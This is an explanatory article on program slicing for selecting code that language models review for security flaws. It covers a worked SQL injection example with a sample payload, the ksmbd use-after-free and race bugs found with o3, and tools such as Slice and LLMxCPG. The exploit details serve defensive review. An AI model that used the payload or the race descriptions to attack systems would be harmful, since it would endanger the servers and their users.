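# Program slicing for language-model security review of large AI-written codebases

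## How program slicing selects code for a reviewer

Program slicing reduces a program to the statements that can affect, or be affected by, a chosen point in it. Mark Weiser defined it in 1979 to help programmers debug and maintain code. Security tools now also use it to choose which parts of a codebase a language model reads when it looks for vulnerabilities.

Language models write much of the code that now needs such a search. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Few other companies are likely to have reached that share. On the code-hosting site GitHub, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) start 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin,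 2026).

People have trouble reviewing code as fast as AI writes it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. They found that agents created a bottleneck in code review, where reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Models now do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

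A large codebase does not fit in a reviewer model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once, measured in tokens (word pieces). At about ten tokens a line, two million lines of code come to twenty million tokens, twenty times the capacity of a one-million-token window. Even when the code fits, a model's accuracy can fall as the input grows, because the few lines that matter are surrounded by thousands that do not. A person or program therefore has to select the code to review. Giving the model one whole file at a time requires no analysis, but the code behind a single flaw may lie across three files and fill only a few lines of each. A slicer selects code by following the connections between statements, even across files.

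### Weiser's definition

Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, started from how programmers debug: they begin with wrong behaviour, look for the code that produced it and ignore the rest. Anyone who maintains a large program written by other people has little choice but to work this way, since understanding the entire system before changing a small part would take too long. A reviewer model reading a codebase for the first time has much the same problem.

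To automate slicing, Weiser needed an exact way to state which behaviour mattered. He used a slicing criterion, a pair ⟨i, V⟩ in which i is a statement and V is a set of variables. He described it as a window on the running program that shows only the values of the variables in V each time the program is about to execute statement i. A slice is a cut-down version of the program that shows the same values through that window.

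Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, put this formally. Run a program P on some input and, just before each statement executes, write down the statement's number and the values of all the variables. Call the whole record T. The projection Proj⟨i,V⟩(T) throws out every entry except those for statement i, and from those it keeps only the values of the variables in V. A program S is a slice of P on ⟨i, V⟩ if it meets two conditions:

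- Deleting zero or more statements from P produces S.
- Whenever P halts on an input with record T, S also halts on that input, with a record T′ such that Proj⟨i,V⟩(T) = Proj⟨i′,V⟩(T′).

Here i′ is i if the slice keeps that statement, and otherwise the nearest later statement that the slice keeps. Weiser's example is a twelve-line program that reads two numbers, X and Y, and computes a total and a sum. Slicing it on X at line 9 leaves only one working line, which reads X and Y.

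These conditions require the slice to run as a program, which is unnecessary when a model only reads it. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) gives a looser definition that suits this purpose better, in which a slice is all the code that may influence the values at a point of interest.

Every program is a slice of itself, so a slice isn't necessarily smaller than the original program. Ideally a slicer would return the smallest slice, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. For example, a program might read X and then branch on its value. One branch runs a long calculation that never touches X and then sets X to 1, while the other sets X to 2. The program ends by printing X. The smallest slice on X at the print statement includes the assignment of 1 only if the program can reach that assignment, which depends on whether the calculation halts. An algorithm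 that always found the smallest slice could therefore determine whether any calculation halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

Practical slicers trace dependences to compute a conservative slice, which has the required properties but may contain unnecessary statements.

### Dependences and the backward search

Amtoft, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2010) noted that research on program slicing has mostly considered two forms of dependence, data dependence and control dependence. One statement has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other set and the program can get from the setting to the use without overwriting that value. A statement has a control dependence on a branch, such as an `if`, when the branch's outcome decides whether the statement runs.

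Weiser's original algorithm works backward from the criterion with a list of relevant variables, which at first is just V. When it reaches a statement that sets a relevant variable, it adds the statement to the slice and replaces that variable on the list with the variables the statement used. This pass leaves out every `if`, because an `if` sets no variable. The algorithm then adds each branch that governs a statement already in the slice, treats the branch and the variables it tests as a new criterion, and repeats the process until a round adds nothing. For a program with n statements and e possible steps from one statement to the next, Weiser gave a worst-case running time of O(n · e · log e) and remarked that the algorithm seemed much faster in practice.

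Many later slicers do the same work on a program dependence graph, which Jeanne Ferrante, Karl Ottenstein and Joe Warren described in 1987 for use in compilers. The graph has a node for each statement and an edge for each dependence of either kind. Once a tool has built it, computing a backward slice is a matter of reachability, that is, of finding every node from which some path of dependences leads to the criterion:

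1. Mark the criterion's statement and put it on a list of statements to visit.
2. Take a statement off the list and look up every statement on which it depends, by data or by control. At the criterion itself, follow data dependences only for the variables in V.
3. Mark each of these that has no mark yet, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty. The marked statements are the slice.

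The search crosses each edge at most once, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Binkley and Gallagher explained in *Program Slicing* that this kind of slice is called "backward" because the search goes from a statement to what it depends on. A forward slice comes from searching the other way, from a statement to whatever depends on it.

### An order lookup

The Python function below answers a customer's web request to see an order. It reads the order number from the request, fetches the order from a database, formats the total and the date, and writes two messages to a log.

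```
 1  def show_order(request):
 2      order_id = request.args["order"]
 3      lang = request.args.get("lang", "en")
 4      started = time.time()
 5      log.info("order page requested")
 6      table = "orders"
 7      if request.args.get("archived"):
 8          table = "orders_archive"
 9      sql = "SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
10      row = db.execute(sql).fetchone()
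11      total = format_money(row["total"], lang)
12      placed = format_date(row["placed"], lang)
13      log.info("order page took %s s", time.time() - started)
14      return render("order.html", total=total, placed=placed)
```

Line 10 sends the query to the database, so the criterion is ⟨10, {sql}⟩. The search then visits these lines:

| Line visited | Data dependences | Control dependence |
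|---|---|---|
| 10 | `sql`, from line 9 | line 1 |
| 9 | `table`, from lines 6 and 8; `order_id`, from line 2 | line 1 |
| 8 | none | line 7 |
| 7 | `request`, from line 1 | line 1 |
| 6 | none | line 1 |
| 2 | `request`, from line 1 | line 1 |
| 1 | none | none |

Line 9 depends on both line 6 and line 8 because either may have set `table` last. Line 7 sets nothing, and it enters the slice only because it decides whether line 8 runs. When the list is empty, seven of the fourteen lines have marks:

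```
 1  def show_order(request):
 2      order_id = request.args["order"]
 6      table = "orders"
 7      if request.args.get("archived"):
 8          table = "orders_archive"
 9      sql = "SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
10      row = db.execute(sql).fetchone()
```

The slice omits the timer, the log messages, the language setting and the formatting, since none of them can change the text of the query. The remaining lines contain a classic flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Line 9 pastes the order number into the command between quotation marks, and nothing checks that it is a number. If a visitor sends `0' OR '1'='1` as the order number, the condition in the command becomes true for every row in the table, and the page shows whichever order the database returns first.

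The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the command and pass `order_id` to the database separately, as a value the database never interprets as a command. The query still depends on line 2 after this fix, and a slice on everything passed to the database still contains the same seven lines. Because the safe and dangerous versions produce slices of the same shape, the reviewer model has to distinguish between them.

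Slicers also have to make assumptions about code that isn't available to them. If line 5 passed `request` to the logger, and the logger's code were unavailable, a conservative slicer would keep the line because the logger might alter the request. Weiser used the same worst-case rule for calls to external procedures. These assumptions make slices larger, and a codebase that relies on many outside libraries requires many of them.

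The slice above is static, so it covers every input the function might receive. A dynamic slice, the other main kind in Tip's survey, covers one particular run. For a request without the `archived` setting, line 8 never executes, and the dynamic slice shrinks to lines 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10. For a request with that setting, line 8 overwrites the value from line 6, and the slice consists of lines 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Dynamic slices are shorter and closer to what happened, which helps a programmer explain a failing run they already have. A security reviewer usually has no such run, and the input that matters is one an attacker has yet to send, so a static slice is the safer default, although it includes more lines.

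### Calls between functions, and the size of real slices

Real applications spread this work over many functions. If line 2 obtained the order number from a helper in another file, `read_param(request, "order")`, the slice would have to include the helper's body, because the helper might reject anything that is not a number and so remove the flaw. To handle calls, Weiser's method first slices the function that contains the criterion. It then creates a new criterion for each function that this one calls (its callees) and each function that calls it (its callers), translating variable names across the call, and slices those functions the same way. The process must end because a program has only finitely many criteria.

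A slicer that follows calls between functions can collect far too much code. If forty request handlers call the helper `read_param`, a slicer that enters it from the order page may leave through all forty callers and collect code from thirty-nine handlers that have no bearing on orders. The slicer has lost the calling context, the record of which call led it into the helper. In 1990 Susan Horwitz, Thomas Reps and David Binkley dealt with this by joining the dependence graphs of all the functions into one and searching it in two phases. In the first phase, the search climbs from the criterion's function to its callers and passes over calls to other functions using shortcut edges, which record which arguments can influence which results. In the second phase, it goes down into the called functions and never climbs back to their callers.

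In *An empirical study of static program slice size*, Binkley, Gold and Harman (2007) computed all the slices of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer in the study, the average slice contained just under one-third of the program. Ignoring calling context made slices 50% larger, which brings the average close to half the program.

Cutting a program to a third of its size helps a person with a debugger, but it helps a model much less. In a program of 136,000 lines, a third is about 45,000 lines, or some 450,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, for a single starting point. A codebase may contain hundreds of database queries, each with its own slice. A tool that prepares slices for a reviewer model therefore has reason to leave out code that a complete slice would include. It may limit the call depth, which is how many calls away from the starting point the code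 may lie, or it may follow data dependences and ignore control dependences. With either limit, the slice is no longer guaranteed to be complete. At a call depth of zero, the model would receive the order lookup without the body of `read_param` and would have to guess whether that helper checks its input.

### Choosing where to start

A programmer who is debugging can use the place where a wrong value appeared as the slicing criterion. A security reviewer starts with no symptom and therefore needs a rule for choosing which statements are worth slicing from.

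Most such rules come from taint analysis, a method of tracking untrusted data through a program. The analyst lists the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, operations that are dangerous if such data reaches them. A tool marks data from a source as tainted, marks any value computed from tainted data as tainted too, and raises a warning if tainted data reaches a sink without going through a step that makes it safe. In the order lookup, the source is the request parameter on line 2, the sink is the database call on line 10, and the tainted path runs through lines 2, 9 and 10.

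That path is shorter than the slice because it leaves out the choice of table on lines 6 to 8. Neither table name comes from the visitor, so the omission does no harm here. In other programs, the omitted code can determine whether the program is safe. If line 7 checked that the order number contained only digits, and the query ran only if it did, the path of tainted data would be the same. Only a tool that follows control dependences would include the check that made the code safe.

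Each sink can serve as a slicing criterion, but a tool must first find the sinks in the code. A dependence graph alone is poorly suited to this because it records that line 10 depends on line 9 but may not record that line 10 calls a function named `execute` whose argument is text. In 2014, Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced the code property graph, which records both. It joins three structures over the same statements: the syntax tree, which breaks each statement into its parts; the control-flow graph, which gives the possible orders of execution; and the program dependence graph. An analyst can then use a single query to find every call to `execute` whose argument depends on a web request. Joern, an open-source static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it), builds code property graphs and runs such queries. Two other widely used static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep,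 also let users write rules that connect sources to sinks.

Slices can be no better than the list of dangerous operations used to create them. If the application talks to its database through a library that the list does not cover, no slice starts at the query, and the model never receives code that it might have understood immediately. The list also cannot catch a missing permission check, such as a check that an order belongs to the customer asking for it, because there is no operation to match. Some systems have no separate slicer and let the model fetch related code as it reads, so the model also chooses where to begin.

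### How many flaws a slicing reviewer catches

A slicing reviewer catches a flaw when three things go right in turn, so the share of flaws it catches is a product:

flaws caught = (share of flaws for which the slicer starts in the right place) × (share of those slices that hold the needed code) × (share of those flaws that the model then recognises)

A reviewer that reads whole files fits the same formula. If it reads every file, the first factor is 1, since no flaw goes unread for want of a starting point. The second is the share of flaws for which one file holds all the code needed. The third is likely to be lower than for slices, because the model has more irrelevant code to read past. The following values are invented for illustration:

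| Reviewer | Starts in the right place | Needed code present | Model recognises the flaw | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, good list of starting points | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Slices, poor list of starting points | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Whole files | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

With the good list, slicing catches 50% of flaws, compared with 40% for whole files. With the poor list, it catches fewer than whole files do, although the slices are just as complete and the model just as able. The two methods catch the same share when the slicer starts in the right place for about 63% of flaws. Even if a stronger model recognised every flaw whose code it saw, slicing with the poor list would catch only 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of all flaws.

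The factors are not independent. Raising the call depth makes a slice more likely to contain the needed code, but it also makes the slice longer, which can lower the share of flaws that the model recognises. The product is also slightly too low, because a model sometimes guesses a flaw correctly from an incomplete slice, using a suggestive function name or a familiar pattern.

Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports. It does not measure false alarms, so evaluations usually also give precision, the share of reports that are real flaws. If a codebase has 100 flaws, a slicing reviewer that files 200 reports and finds 50 of the flaws has a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.25. A whole-file reviewer that files 80 reports and finds 40 of the flaws has a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.50. Many studies combine the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision ×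 recall ÷ (precision + recall). The slicing reviewer has an F1 of 0.33, lower than the whole-file reviewer's 0.44, even though it finds more flaws.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare flaws are in the code under review. A model might recognise half of all flawed slices and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. On a test set of 100 flawed and 100 clean slices, it would produce 50 correct reports and one false alarm, a precision of 0.98. In a codebase with 100 flawed and 9,900 clean slices, it would produce 50 correct reports and 99 false alarms, a precision of 0.34.

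## A Linux kernel audit with small and large inputs

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how he tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find the same flaw first in about 3,300 lines of code and then in about 12,000. The code came from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. Because ksmbd accepts requests from other machines and runs with the kernel's full privileges, a flaw in it can let a remote attacker take over the server.

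Heelan had been auditing ksmbd manually, and for the test he used a vulnerability he had already found, CVE-2025-37778.

### The known flaw and the code around it

CVE-2025-37778 is a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after giving it back to the system. The system may by then have put other data in that block, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes control the program.

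For each client session, ksmbd keeps a record, `sess`, with a pointer, `sess->user`, to a second record that describes the user. A client logs in by sending a session setup request, and it can send another one later to log in again. When the client uses Kerberos, a network login system, the code does roughly this:

```
kerberos_login(sess):
    if sess is already valid:
        free(sess->user)
    err = check_ticket(sess)      # can fail before it sets a new sess->user
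    return err

session_setup(sess):
    err = kerberos_login(sess)
    if err and sess->user:
        look at sess->user->flags   # reads the freed record
```

The code would be safe only if the ticket check always supplied a new user record or nothing read the old one after a failure, and neither is true. NIST's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* identifies the session setup function as the one that later accesses the freed memory. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to work out how a client can reach the second login with a valid session, which paths through the ticket check leave the pointer unchanged, and what reads the pointer afterwards. Heelan thought he could explain all of this to a colleague in ten minutes.

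He wanted to choose the code by a rule that an automated tool could follow. He started with the function that handles session setup requests and included every function it calls, directly or indirectly, to a call depth of three. He also added the code that reads a request from the network, parses it, picks a handler and later closes the connection, because without it the model would have to guess how the data structures were set up. The total was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

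A tool could apply that rule, but Heelan already knew the flaw when he picked the handler and chose a depth of three, which brought in all the code needed to understand it. Because he had fixed the starting point and ensured the input was complete in advance, his runs on it measured only whether the model recognised the flaw. The input was also longer than a program slice would be, because it kept whole functions, including statements unrelated to `sess->user`.

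### Eight finds against one

For the large input, Heelan combined the handlers for all the SMB commands with the code that sets up connections, closes them, and picks handlers. He ran o3 on each input 100 times, with no tools and no way to fetch more code. Each time, he told it to look for use-after-free flaws, briefly explained how ksmbd works, and asked it to report nothing rather than a doubtful flaw.

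| Input | Lines | Tokens | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session setup handler | 3,300 | 27,000 | 8 of 100 |
| All command handlers | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1 of 100 |

Both inputs fit in o3's context window of 200,000 tokens, so the model had room for all of the text each time.

Even on the small input, o3 usually missed the flaw. In 66 runs it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted 28 reports as false. Together with the 8 correct reports, that makes 102, which is more than the number of runs. He does not explain the excess, but a run that filed two reports would count twice. About 22% of the reports on the small input were correct. For the large input, he gives only a rough signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50.

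If input size made no difference, nine finds in 200 runs would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.035). This is moderate evidence that the longer input hurt o3's performance on this flaw. The evidence comes from one flaw and one model, on code chosen by someone who already knew about the flaw, and more runs of the same test would not show whether the result holds for other flaws.

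Length may not explain the whole drop either. Heelan does not say whether the large input kept every helper function down to a call depth of three. If it left some out, the missing code could also have contributed to o3's drop.

Heelan also tried two Anthropic models on the small input. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. He took this to mean that o3 was two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7, but the same test gives p = 0.21 for o3's 8 finds against Sonnet 3.7's 3, so chance could easily explain the difference.

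Most of the small input's advantage comes from knowing which handler contains the flaw. At 8% a run, nine runs on the small input give a better than even chance of finding it and use about 240,000 tokens of input. At 1% a run, the large input needs 69 runs and 6.9 million tokens, or 28 times as many. But a reviewer who doesn't know where the flaw is has to check every handler. SMB's current versions define 19 commands, and nine runs on each, at 27,000 tokens a run, would use about 4.6 million tokens. The large input already covers all the handlers, so it would use only about 1.5 times as many tokens as the small inputs. That gap would be wider if other handlers need less code than session setup, as they may.

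### A flaw between two handlers

While reading the output from the large input, Heelan came across a report of a flaw he had not known about. It became CVE-2025-37899. Here too ksmbd frees `sess->user` too early, but this time in the handler for logoff requests, and the flaw appears only when two threads run at once. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side.)

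SMB 3.0 lets a client attach a second connection to an existing session. Different threads can then handle requests from the two connections while sharing one session record and one user record. The logoff handler waits for outstanding requests to finish before it frees the user record, but it waits only for those on its own connection. The two threads can interleave like this:

| Step | Thread A, serving connection 2 | Thread B, serving connection 1 |
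|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a write request and looks up the session | |
| 2 | | Starts a logoff and waits for connection 1 to go idle |
| 3 | | Frees `sess->user` |
| 4 | Reads `sess->user` and gets freed memory | |
| 5 | | Sets `sess->user` to NULL, meaning "no record" |

If thread A reads the pointer after step 5 instead, it gets NULL and the kernel may crash, which still lets an attacker take the server offline.

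Namjae Jeon's earlier patch, *fix user-after-free from session log off*, had fixed half of this problem. It followed a report of another race between logoff and session setup, and it gave the session record a reference count, which tracks current uses so that the kernel doesn't free the record too soon. The user record inside the session still had no such count, as noted in o3's report.

A slicer that follows one thread at a time would not connect the free to the read. The logoff handler overwrites the pointer with NULL in the next statement after the free, so within a single thread the freed pointer never reaches the write handler. A slicer working backward from the line in the write handler that reads `sess->user` would therefore find no data dependence on the free. Following function calls would not connect the two handlers either, because neither calls the other.

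A slicer that treated the server as a loop over requests might include the line that sets the pointer to NULL, and a model might then notice the free next to it. But the slice would show the logoff finishing before the write began, and that order is harmless.

Slicers for threaded programs add a kind of edge called interference dependence, which links a value that one thread sets to its use in another thread running at the same time. Such a slicer could connect the two handlers. But in a server where almost any two requests may overlap, every read of a shared field gains an edge from every handler that writes to that field, which makes the slices larger.

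The large input included the logoff handler, which the small input lacked, along with the other handlers that use the same record, so o3 could compare them without anyone having predicted that they were related. Heelan does not say how many of the 100 runs reported the new flaw, so its detection rate is unknown, and he did not test the logoff handler on its own. A much smaller input might have been enough. In *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (2025), the repair merged into the kernel in April, he gives session setup as an example of code that the other thread could be running. An input with only the logoff and session setup handlers, chosen because they share `sess->user`, would have contained both the free and a use of the freed record.

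The repair deletes the four lines that free the user record at logoff. The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's fix for the Kerberos flaw, which set the pointer to NULL straight after the free. The logoff handler already did that and was still vulnerable. Red Hat's *Bug 2367536 (CVE-2025-37924)* (2025) records the remaining problem as a separate vulnerability, in which another thread can use the record after the free but before the pointer is set to NULL. When Heelan reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found that some contained the same mistake, while others included the observation that setting the pointer to NULL was not enough.

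### Slice automates the selection

Heelan chose his starting point by hand. A developer who publishes as noperator, in *slice*, described a tool in August 2025 that finds starting points automatically. Slice pairs a static analyser with two language models, and its test was to find the Kerberos flaw again in ksmbd's 58 files, which contain 26,400 lines, or about 204,000 tokens. It works in four steps:

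1. CodeQL searches the source for places where one function frees an object and another uses it. It does so without building the program, which means it can also work on fragments and on code that doesn't compile. The built-in CodeQL queries found nothing, so noperator wrote a much more permissive one, which returned 1,722 candidates.
2. Tree-sitter, a parser that can read source code without compiling it, extracts the full text of the freeing function, the using function and any functions between them. Slice keeps a candidate only if calls connect the two functions within a depth of three. This leaves 217.
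3. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, checks whether the program can reach the use after the free and whether both operate on the same object. Nine candidates pass.
4. GPT-5 examines these nine in more depth, working out what would trigger the flaw, whether an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. One remains, and it is the Kerberos flaw.

The first step needed a workaround because CodeQL ran without a build and couldn't determine which compile options were on. Sections of a C program can be marked to compile only when a certain option is on, and the Kerberos login code is marked this way. noperator reversed the conditions throughout the source so that CodeQL would read the login code.

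The run took about seven minutes and cost $3.39, $1.75 for the small model and $1.64 for the large one. Slice found the flaw in all ten of ten consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35 per run. One of the ten also produced a second report about a different part of ksmbd, and noperator had not yet checked that report.

Slice found the flaw in all ten runs and o3 found it in 8% of runs, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the selection of code. GPT-5 is a newer model than o3, and noperator never ran it on Heelan's 27,000-token input. The query was also written with a known target. The filtering clearly made each task smaller, since GPT-5 mini read about 1,800 tokens per candidate, one-fifteenth of Heelan's small input, and answered a narrow question about two named functions. Ten successes are too few to establish that Slice is perfectly reliable,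 because a tool that succeeds 75% of the time would find the flaw in all ten runs about 6% of the time.

Slice didn't report the logoff flaw, although the code it scanned still contained it. noperator scanned version 6.15-rc3 of the kernel, and Torvalds merged the fix for the next release candidate in *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*. Slice probably missed the flaw because its second step requires a chain of calls between the function that frees an object and the function that uses it, and no such chain connects the logoff handler to a write on another connection. That requirement helped remove seven-eighths of the candidates before any model read them, but it also excludes flaws of this kind.

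### Later models on kernel code

These experiments date from 2025, and their detection rates are a poor guide to current models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Heelan's 100-run comparison on a newer model, but later models have found more flaws in the same server. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes a closely related flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in ksmbd. The logoff handler still waited only for its own connection, so it could free the settings of a shared folder while a request on another connection was using them. Anthropic reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and a fix entered the kernel on 18 March. Claude found the flaw by reading the code, and Anthropic had not reproduced it by running the program. Anthropic does not say how much code was in the model's context.

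Agents that choose which code to read have also found new kernel flaws. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* reports two remotely exploitable memory errors in ksmbd that were found this way. Race conditions remain harder for agents than most other flaws. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on reproducing kernel flaws that already had patches, and the agents succeeded much less often when the flaw depended on a race.

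Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) comes closest to repeating Heelan's comparison on newer models, but it uses two other flaws, one in the OpenBSD kernel and one in the FreeBSD kernel. Semgrep gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first the whole file and then only the function with the flaw, running each model eight times on each input. A model given only one function can't pick the wrong one, so a fairer measure is whether it explained how the flaw works. In the FreeBSD flaw, a rounding step lets an attacker get past a length check. The models identified that step in 16 of 24 runs on the function and in 2 of 24 on the whole file. For the OpenBSD flaw, they worked out at least two of its three components in 14 of 24 runs on the function and in none on the whole file.

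Those gaps are wider than Heelan's, and they come from stronger models. But Semgrep sells tools that narrow down the code models read, and it chose each function knowing where the flaw was. Putting a whole file in a single prompt is also a weak way to review it. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* describes running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as agents that reviewed code in chunks, on flaws that included some from FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Vidoc concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic had attributed to Mythos.

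## LLMxCPG, a detector trained on slices

noperator wrote the query for ksmbd by hand, knowing which flaw it had to find. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, gave that job to a language model. Their system, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, takes unfamiliar C or C++ code, writes its own queries to find a suspicious path, cuts the code down to a slice around that path, and labels the slice vulnerable or safe. It uses two open models with 32 billion parameters each. The researchers fine-tuned both, which means they trained an existing model further on examples of a single task.

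LLMxCPG looks only for memory flaws: reads and writes outside a buffer, integer overflows, double frees and use-after-free bugs. It leaves out race conditions, such as the logoff flaw in ksmbd, because these depend on what happens while the program runs.

### From code to slice to label

The system works in five steps:

1. The query model reads the code and writes queries in CPGQL, the query language of Joern. Nobody tells it what kind of flaw to look for or where. Its last query has to ask for the paths along which data flows from a source to a sink.
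2. Joern builds a code property graph, runs the queries and returns the paths it finds.
3. A standard query collects the variables that interact with a path, meaning those that appear on the same line as one of its steps.
4. Joern computes a backward slice from the path and these variables.
5. The labelling model reads the slice and judges whether it is vulnerable.

The third step matters because a path can leave out code needed to identify a flaw. In CVE-2020-9365, a function in an FTP server compares two strings. It reads as many characters as the first string contains, so it runs past the end of the second string if the second is shorter. The path follows the first string's length into the loop that reads the characters, but it omits the second string's definition, which a reviewer needs to tell whether that string is too short.

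In the last step, the labelling model gives no explanation. The system takes the scores the model assigns to its two possible answers, l_v for "vulnerable" and l_s for "safe", and turns them into a probability:

p = e^(l_v) ÷ (e^(l_v) + e^(l_s))

It labels the slice vulnerable if p is above a threshold, γ.

CVE-2011-3359 shows how much code the slicing removes. This flaw is in a Linux driver for wireless network hardware, in an 85-line function that handles incoming frames (units of network data). LLMxCPG cuts the function to 18 lines, which do roughly this:

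```
dma_rx(ring, slot):
    len = frame length, read from the frame's header
    if len > ring.rx_buffersize:
        (loop over the buffers that the frame fills)
        go to drop
    skb_put(skb, len + ring.frameoffset)
drop:
    return
```

The driver stores each frame at a fixed offset in its buffer, so the frame needs `len + frameoffset` bytes, but the check compares only `len` with the buffer's size. If the buffer held 2,400 bytes and the offset were 30, a frame of 2,390 bytes would pass the check but need 2,420 bytes. `skb_put` crashes the kernel when the data doesn't fit in the buffer. The source is `len`, and the sink is the call to `skb_put`.

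These 18 lines are not quite a backward slice as Weiser defined it, because they omit the code that sets the header and the packet buffer, and they keep a loop that has no effect on `skb_put`. But they contain the two lines a reviewer most needs, the check and the call.

The flawed and repaired functions differ only in the check, and so do their slices. The labelling model therefore has to determine whether one condition accounts for the offset. Differences this small are common. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) studied 200 flawed functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ code, and found that 58 of the fixes only insert code, typically a check before a dangerous statement that stays the same.

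Models without special training are bad at writing CPGQL, because few examples of it exist for them to learn from. DeepSeek-v3 produced valid queries for 132 of 1,278 test samples. Qwen2.5-Coder, which Lekssays and colleagues later fine-tuned, did so for 19. One typical mistake was to search for calls to `print` with a command that compares `print` with the text of the whole call, including its arguments, so the search finds nothing.

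To create training examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-v3 draft queries and ran them in Joern. They returned any error message to DeepSeek for up to two more attempts, and discarded queries that still failed. The model they trained on the remaining queries wrote valid queries for all 1,278 samples. However, Joern accepts any query with correct syntax, even one that looks for the wrong flaw.

### Results on five test sets

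Lekssays and colleagues trained LLMxCPG on parts of PrimeVul and FormAI, a collection of AI-written C programs, and tested it on other parts of both. They also tested it on three sets of real code not used in training. SVEN contains code from security fixes on GitHub. The ReposVul samples are larger, with files averaging 659 lines, and come from 53 projects. The last set contains flaws published between January and May 2025. Slicing removed between 67.84% (PrimeVul) and 90.93% (ReposVul) of the code.

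| Test set | Flawed / clean samples | Code removed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every sample is called vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI | 185 / 198 | 79% | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.808 | 0.651 |
| PrimeVul | 40 / 40 | 68% | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| SVEN | 259 / 259 | 70% | 0.602 | 0.559 | 0.953 | 0.705 | 0.667 |
| ReposVul | 60 / 60 | 91% | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0.667 |
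| 2025 flaws | 57 / 57 | not given | 0.600 | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

Accuracy is the share of samples that the system labels correctly. The last column is arithmetic. On a balanced test set, labeling every sample vulnerable gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so the F1 is 0.667.

### AI-written programs in FormAI

LLMxCPG did best on FormAI, the collection that gives the most direct evidence about AI-written code. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) had nine language models write its 331,000 C programs for *How secure is AI-generated Code*. They checked each program with a model checker called ESBMC. It translates a program into logical formulas and searches for an execution that breaks a safety rule, such as staying within the bounds of an array. ESBMC returns any such execution it finds as evidence of the flaw.

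At least 62% of the programs had a flaw. Even very simple programs can have several. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a program that adds two numbers, the result had three flaws: the sum could overflow, and so could each of the two calls that read the user's input.

LLMxCPG's labelling model learned mostly from AI-written code, because 10,324 of the 12,944 training samples came from FormAI. The model labelled 312 of 383 test programs correctly.

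This result is less informative about large AI-written codebases. FormAI programs average 86 lines, so any current model could read an entire program, and slicing cut them to about 18 lines. The programs also come from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Code Llama 13B, which are far weaker than the models that write code today.

The FormAI test is also easier than SVEN in one respect, because its flawed and clean samples are unrelated programs, whereas SVEN pairs each flawed sample with a repaired version. A detector can tell a function from its repaired version only by finding the flaw. On FormAI, it could do fairly well by learning which kinds of program tend to be flawed, such as those that read a lot of user input. This may explain part of the fall in accuracy from 0.815 on FormAI to 0.602 on SVEN.

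*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker and its uses, describes the flaws in FormAI as similar to those in human-written code: buffer overflows, unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers. Results on human-written C are therefore likely to be relevant to AI-written C, at least for memory flaws.

### False alarms and thresholds

On SVEN, LLMxCPG scored an F1 of 0.705, while four earlier detectors scored between 0.31 and 0.55. Labeling every function vulnerable would score 0.667, which is better than all four and only slightly worse than LLMxCPG. LLMxCPG's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 95% of the flawed functions and 75% of the clean ones. At those rates, in a codebase with 100 flawed and 9,900 clean functions, it would produce about 95 correct reports and 7,400 false alarms.

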